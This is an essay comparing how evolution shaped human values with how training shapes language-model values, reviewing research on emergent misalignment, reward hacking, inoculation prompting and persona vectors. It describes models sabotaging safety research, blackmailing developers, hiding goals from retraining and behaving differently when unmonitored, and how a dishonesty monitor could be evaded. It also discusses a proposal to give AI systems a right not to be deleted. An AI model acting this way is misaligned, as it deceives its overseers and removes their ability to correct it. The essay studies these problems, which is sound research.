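If the rule came from the aversion, as Sesardic thinks it could have, then people brought a crude disposition closer to the target by putting it into words. Similarly, training might give a language model a tendency to produce answers that raters like, and the model might use a concept it already had to describe that tendency as a commitment to being helpful. If it then acted on that description, it would be better aligned than its training required.

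There are two reasons not to count on this. First, the improvement was partly luck, because "sibling" happened to be the obvious category. The obvious description of another disposition could just as easily be further from the target than the cue was. Second, people's feelings kept following the cue after they had the rule. A model might likewise state the right principle and still act on the cue, so developers shouldn't treat what a model says about its values as proof of what it will do.

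**If people made the rule because they noticed harm to children**, the aversion contributed little, and its misfires have little bearing on how the rule turned out. The lesson is then more encouraging, because creatures that cared about children and could learn from experience found roughly the right rule themselves, even though nothing in their genes referred to inbreeding. For AI, this would be a reason to worry less about instilling each rule separately and more about whether a system cares about the people affected and can foresee what will happen to them. But training would still have to instil that concern. Selection seems to have instilled concern for children through cues and rewards, and this theory works only because that concern carried over well to new situations.

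If the taboo spread because it helped families gain allies or helped groups grow, its resemblance to what selection favoured is partly a coincidence. The AI counterpart would then be whatever makes some systems more widely used than others, such as competition between companies, rather than the training of any one system.

Nobody knows which of these accounts is right, so we can't conclude from the taboo that AI systems with human concepts will correct their own misfires. But the taboo is some evidence that a creature's explicit values can be better than the cues that shaped its feelings.

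### What developers can do that a genome can't

Developers can describe the values they want in words, whereas a genome cannot contain an instruction such as "be honest". In the Constitutional AI method, for example, developers write a list of principles and train the model to criticise and revise its own answers according to those principles.

Heylighen thinks that describing human values in words alone would leave too much out, because people aren't aware of most of the values they rely on. Even someone choosing what to buy by a list of 24 criteria couldn't say exactly how much each should count. He gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat.

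In his view, human text supplies much of what the instructions leave out. If a language model has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to write "wrong" than "a sport", because that is how people write. He thinks that, for the same reason, a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material. Developers can't predict where a network will represent a concept such as honesty, and Turner argued that genes likewise can't specify where a brain will represent one. But developers can wait until the concept has formed and then give the model thousands of examples that depend on it.

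Heylighen goes too far when he puts the probability of the paperclip suggestion at zero. His argument fits pretraining, which rewards a model for writing what people would write, but reinforcement learning can make an unlikely action common if that action scores well. Suppose a model takes some harmful shortcut once in a million attempts, and each reward doubles the odds of its doing so again. After 20 rewards the odds are about even, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. This would take only about two million attempts, because each reward makes the next occurrence come sooner.

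He also argues that no system could pursue one goal at all costs, because it would have to consider too many possibilities. Chess alone has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. This rules out a perfect maximizer, but a system could still pursue a single goal well enough to be dangerous, just as chess programs beat every human player without examining all those sequences.

Another drawback of learning from human text is that it contains the misfires of human values along with the values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what *evolutionary debunking arguments* mean for AI. Such an argument challenges a value by pointing to how people came to have it. For instance, someone might argue that people condemn Julie and Mark only because of a mechanism that evolved to prevent the birth of unhealthy children, which wasn't possible in this case. If some such arguments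 are right, a system that copied human values perfectly would copy some that people ought to give up. This problem would remain even if developers could install any value they liked, because they would still have to decide which values to aim for.

Developers can also look inside the system to some extent. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find representations in AI systems that people can understand, though he warns that researchers may be more likely to notice those than the strange ones. Natural selection involves no such inspection. It could not act against an aversion that responded to companions instead of siblings until the two were different people and the mismatch led to fewer children.

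Developers who find a fault can retrain the system, often within weeks. Heylighen accepts that a language model won't always choose the morally better option, but says the same of its users, who are harder to monitor and retrain. If AI systems had an aversion like the one in the children's home, developers could collect cases of unrelated companions and use them to train the aversion away, while natural selection would need thousands of years to remove it.

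However, genomes have the clear advantage of reliably producing people who love their children and mind when their friends suffer. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks what code would give a brain-like AI system good social motives, and calls this an unsolved problem. Developers can describe sympathy in words, but nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would produce it as dependably as the human reward does.

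### Whether AI would inherit human selfishness

*The Selfish Machine* argues that some fears about AI mistakenly assume it will want power because people do. Natural selection is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish, aggressive creatures, so people are tempted to see their own faults in machines with a different history. Heylighen agrees, and adds that a language model, unlike a living thing, has no need to keep itself going. In his view, developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems submissive. He worries more about chatbots that flatter vulnerable people and encourage their delusions.

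This is a good reason not to expect jealousy or a love of rank in an AI system merely because humans have them. But companies also compete, and competition could favour systems that are hard to replace or good at getting resources, even if nobody wanted those traits. A system with no interest in survival for its own sake might still resist being switched off so that it could finish a task. Heylighen thinks the moral common sense that models learn from text would prevent such steps. In some experiments, though, language models have behaved differently when they inferred that nobody was monitoring them.

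### When the system can respond to its training

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues in *Against Coercion* (2026) that the ability to retrain AI systems is less of an advantage than it seems, because a system with goals that extend into the future has a reason to hide them from anyone who might change them. This problem doesn't arise in evolution, since a woman with an unusual aversion couldn't protect it from natural selection by pretending not to have it. If Sekatskaya is right, good behaviour under the threat of retraining is weak evidence of good values, and both mappings leave out a serious danger.

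She considers whether AI systems might come to share human morality anyway. They could absorb moral patterns from human text or learn them from deliberate training. They could also arrive at similar norms because they face similar problems, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. For instance, any social creature benefits from a rule against killing members of its own group. Similar problems could produce norms of cooperation, as long as AI systems and people need each other, but not the incest taboo. An AI system has no siblings and can't have unhealthy children, so it would have no reason to condemn incest unless it had learned to from people or cared about the families involved.

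Sekatskaya also sees an important difference between DNA and a network's parameters. People can't change their genes or rewire their brains at will, but a system that controlled its own servers could delete its moral sense. She compares this to a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a large reward, because they care about babies *now* and can see what they would do after taking it. An AI system might refuse to delete its moral sense for the same reason, but only if it really held the values it would be deleting. The comparison therefore doesn't help with the original problem of how to instil those values.

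Her solution is a contract in which people would give advanced AI systems a legal right not to be deleted, and ownership of their own parameters and computing power. In return, the systems would obey the law and contribute to the economy. She argues that a system whose existence was secure would have little to gain from a risky takeover, and that other AI systems would help to stop any that tried. She would extend these rights gradually, as each side showed it could be trusted.

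The proposed contract could reduce one motive for deception, but developers would give up much of what distinguishes them from a genome. If training has left a system with an aversion to the wrong people, or a taste for the wrong outcomes, developers can correct it only by changing its parameters, and they would need its consent to do that under the contract. The contract also depends on AI systems needing people to run power stations and make chips. Sekatskaya accepts that robots might eventually do this work, and in that case peace would depend on the other AI systems and on whatever values training had instilled.

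## How values generalise in trained language models

The closest laboratory match to a misfiring cue comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right had been a perfect cue to the coin, much as growing up together was a good cue to kinship. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the result, and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin at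 random in only 2 per cent of the training levels. They also compared their result with human evolution. The comparison suits this case well because the network had no concept of a coin when training began. It would suit the case less well if a system that already understood coins had also run past them.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Language models have learned many human concepts by the time developers start to shape their behaviour, and this can make narrow training change their behaviour more widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a fairly small set of examples) to write insecure code. In the examples, users asked for programming help and got code with security flaws that nobody had requested or mentioned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way also praised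 Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of test questions, about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, as rated by another language model. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that writing insecure code for a teacher requires no bad intentions, whereas slipping it to an unsuspecting customer looks malicious.

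An example with invented numbers shows why it could matter whether the user asked for a flaw. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the character answering the user means well. A malicious programmer would leave a flaw in half of all answers, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident in 5 per cent. The malicious programmer is then ten times as likely to write a flawed answer, so three flawed answers make the odds even. If the user has asked for a flaw, both programmers would supply one, and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 after any number of examples. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but in pretraining a network predicts text better if it picks up what sort of person is writing, and fine-tuning may strengthen whichever character best fits the examples.

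This supports the comparison with learning in a human lifetime. A boy whose father praises him for a hard rugby tackle learns something different from one praised for knocking down a stranger, even if the movements are the same. Under natural selection, a gene spreads or disappears regardless of what anyone thought the act meant.

The misalignment could also be broad because the parameters that make insecure code more likely happen to affect other behaviour, regardless of what the examples mean. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B. As a network processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and a trait often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared a small set of directions that the model already had before fine-tuning. Removing these directions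 from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent. Removing them only from the changes that training made to the parameters had almost no effect (26.6 per cent). If the overlap in parameters were the cause, we would expect the opposite, though this result comes from a single model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62 per cent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and adjusting features brought a misaligned model nearly back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination, so the bad character seems to come from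 human writing.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises such explanations for depending on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and asks whether the spread would look surprising from the original model's perspective. It may not, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, were able to use activations recorded before the fine-tuning to predict how misaligned the answers to particular questions would be. This is compatible with the account in terms of meaning, because on both views a model generalises along connections it already has.

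### Misalignment behind a cue

The control with the security class did not remove misalignment as fully as it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent when they worded the questions like the training requests. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 per cent. When they diluted bad examples with harmless ones, misalignment again appeared mainly on questions that resembled the training data.

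| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions that resemble the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% (user is bored on a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% (answer formatted as code) |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Under 2.1% | 43.3% (answer formatted as code) |
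| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% (answer for use in a class) |

These models have something like a response to a cue. One of them learned to behave badly when the sea came up, because its training data paired fish recipes with poison. This response is much broader than the aversion to a childhood companion, since the cue brings back the whole range of misconduct in answers that have nothing to do with recipes or code.

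Developers can't easily test for this, because they would have to guess the cue. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then passed the ordinary tests, but when it had to format its answers as code, 0.41 per cent of them were still misaligned.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Few developers would deliberately teach a model to write insecure code, but many reward bad behaviour by accident. For example, a coding exercise may accept any answer that passes automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass by ending the program before the tests run. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks in reinforcement learning later sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. According to Dubiński and colleagues, subsequent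 safety training on conversations removed the misconduct there, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model worked on tasks by itself.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still exploited them, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models.

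In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated both findings with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. They then measured misconduct in staged scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models that hadn't, unless their instructions had described cheating as acceptable, in which case the two groups scored about the same.

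The argument from evolution implies that a model would value passing tests, or some odd stand-in for passing them. Blackmail and sabotage don't obviously reflect either value. A reader of human stories might expect them from a character who cheats, and they became rarer when the model had permission to cheat in the same way. This again fits the comparison with a lifetime better than the comparison with evolution. Evidence that the misconduct made sense only as a way to get higher scores, or that permission made no difference, would count against this reading.

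Jose and Stastny mention that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested. In another study, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography (his favourite composer was Wagner, for instance). When asked its name in the same format as those answers, the model answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. Training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying almost eliminated this in nine out of ten runs. But when the researchers repeated the instruction after training, the models nearly always answered that they were Hitler, and some often did so even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. The words shared by the two instructions had apparently become a cue, regardless of what the instructions meant.

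Inoculation may work better in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them, then tested it with the same instruction. On the test questions, 21.6 per cent of its replies were misaligned after it learned from another model's answers, compared with 11.6 per cent after it learned from its own. With DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers reduced the figure from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. It still fell to 6.3 per cent when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, so the reasoning itself may account for little of the drop.

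### False answers that a model takes to be true

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, none of them harmful in themselves, and varied how wrong the answers were. After training on slightly wrong answers in mathematics, 4 per cent of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60 per cent after training on absurdly wrong ones.

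They then taught the model single false facts, each in two versions. For the first, they generated the training answers by telling a model to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. For the second, they described a coherent world in which the fact was true and had consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so only the answers differed. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

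To find out why, they used a *probe*, a simple formula that uses a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The more strongly the probe still favoured the true fact after training, the more misaligned the model was. Among models trained on the first version, the correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from training a model to state what it still represents as false. Similarly, praising a child for saying something false may teach her only that mistake if she believes it, but may also teach her to lie if she knows it is false.

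This is good evidence that more than the content of an answer matters, but it doesn't fully separate meaning from wording, because the two versions differed enough in wording for a simple word count to tell them apart. At the same probe score, the first version still tended to produce more misalignment, so either the probe misses part of what the model represents or something else in the wording matters. A decisive test would change the wording just as much without affecting whether the model took the fact to be true. If misalignment still changed, the explanation would be wrong.

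### Teaching principles and the reasons for them

If models generalise from what an example seems to mean, developers could try to supply the meaning themselves. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic intends Claude to have, and they say the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic says it explains its reasons in the document because this makes training "more likely to cultivate good values".

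*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching a model reasons improves its behaviour. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different kinds of examples.

| Additional training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
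| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of a model resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About as many tokens, with more reasoning about ethics | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Training on examples of the right behaviour had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Training on advice to users worked far better, even though the users faced the dilemmas and the model only discussed them. This is the clearest support so far for comparing training with upbringing, since genetic inheritance involves no explanation. But the examples with reasons were also better written and expressed more of the values the test measured, so the reasons may not have produced the benefit. Training a model on equally polished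 answers that give bad or irrelevant reasons for the same good conduct could test this. If it worked as well, the original reasons would not explain the benefit.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

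Jose and Stastny had much less success with documents. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents describing the exploitation of tests as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model defended this view under hostile questioning and approved of its own cheating. It should therefore have been immune to the effects of learning to cheat. Instead it ended up *more* misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs against 0.25 to 0.36 in five. (By chance, the four highest scores would all fall in the document group about once in 126 times.) Some of the difference was there before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it more likely to use blackmail.

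Documents did work when Jose and Stastny used them to create a new association. They trained Llama on documents saying that models which exploit tests judge actions by their consequences. When Llama then learned to cheat, it began to cite consequences to justify its answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add an association but can't easily break an old one, such as the one in human writing between cheating and bad character. That would help explain Anthropic's better result, because its documents added detail to a character that was already mostly good, and its later training didn't reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

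The Llama result is also a reason for caution about asking models what they value, since this model could defend a view of cheating that did not improve what it learned from cheating. Kutasov and colleagues noticed a smaller gap of the same sort. Their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

### Finding a concept inside the network

Developers can also search a trained network for the concept they want to influence. One method, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025, uses *persona vectors*. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language:

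1. Write instructions that bring out the trait, such as dishonesty, and others that bring out its opposite.
2. Record the model's activations as it answers questions under each set of instructions.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The difference, *v*, is the persona vector.
4. To change the trait, replace each activation *h* with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

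Developers can also monitor how far the activations move along *v*, which may reveal an unwanted change during training. Turner thinks a genome lacks this kind of access. The method works in whatever network the developers have, wherever that network represents dishonesty, because they use language to pick out the examples.

A persona vector is still only a cue to the trait it is named after. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used persona vectors to examine two versions of a dataset of false facts before training on them. Both versions scored higher than true facts on dishonesty and manipulativeness, but they scored about the same as each other, even though training on one caused more misalignment. The "dishonesty" vector seems to have responded to falsehood, which usually goes with dishonesty but was equally present in both versions.

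*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, describes a method that doesn't require developers to choose the traits in advance. For each layer of the network, it estimates how a small change in the activations *h* there would alter the final layer, from which the model's next word comes. It averages this over a thousand varied texts:

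*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Multiplying an activation by *J* and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say then or later. In a model that its developers had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". In some tests of good behaviour, the list included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out hidden misconduct. Low rates of blackmail in staged scenarios, including those of Kutasov and colleagues, may therefore be partly due to models recognising that they are being tested.

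Gurnee and colleagues also used their method to study an unusual way of instilling values. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted tasks, even though they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared on the list during those tasks, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence of access than a correlation would be, because it indicates that the concepts helped cause the improvement rather than just accompanying it.

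In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and most of what a model represents never appears on the list. So if "trick" is missing from the list, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

If developers included such readings in the training objective, by rewarding a model whenever its dishonesty score was low, training would favour any change that lowered the score. The model could lower it by becoming honest or by representing the same deception in some other direction, and either change would earn the same reward.
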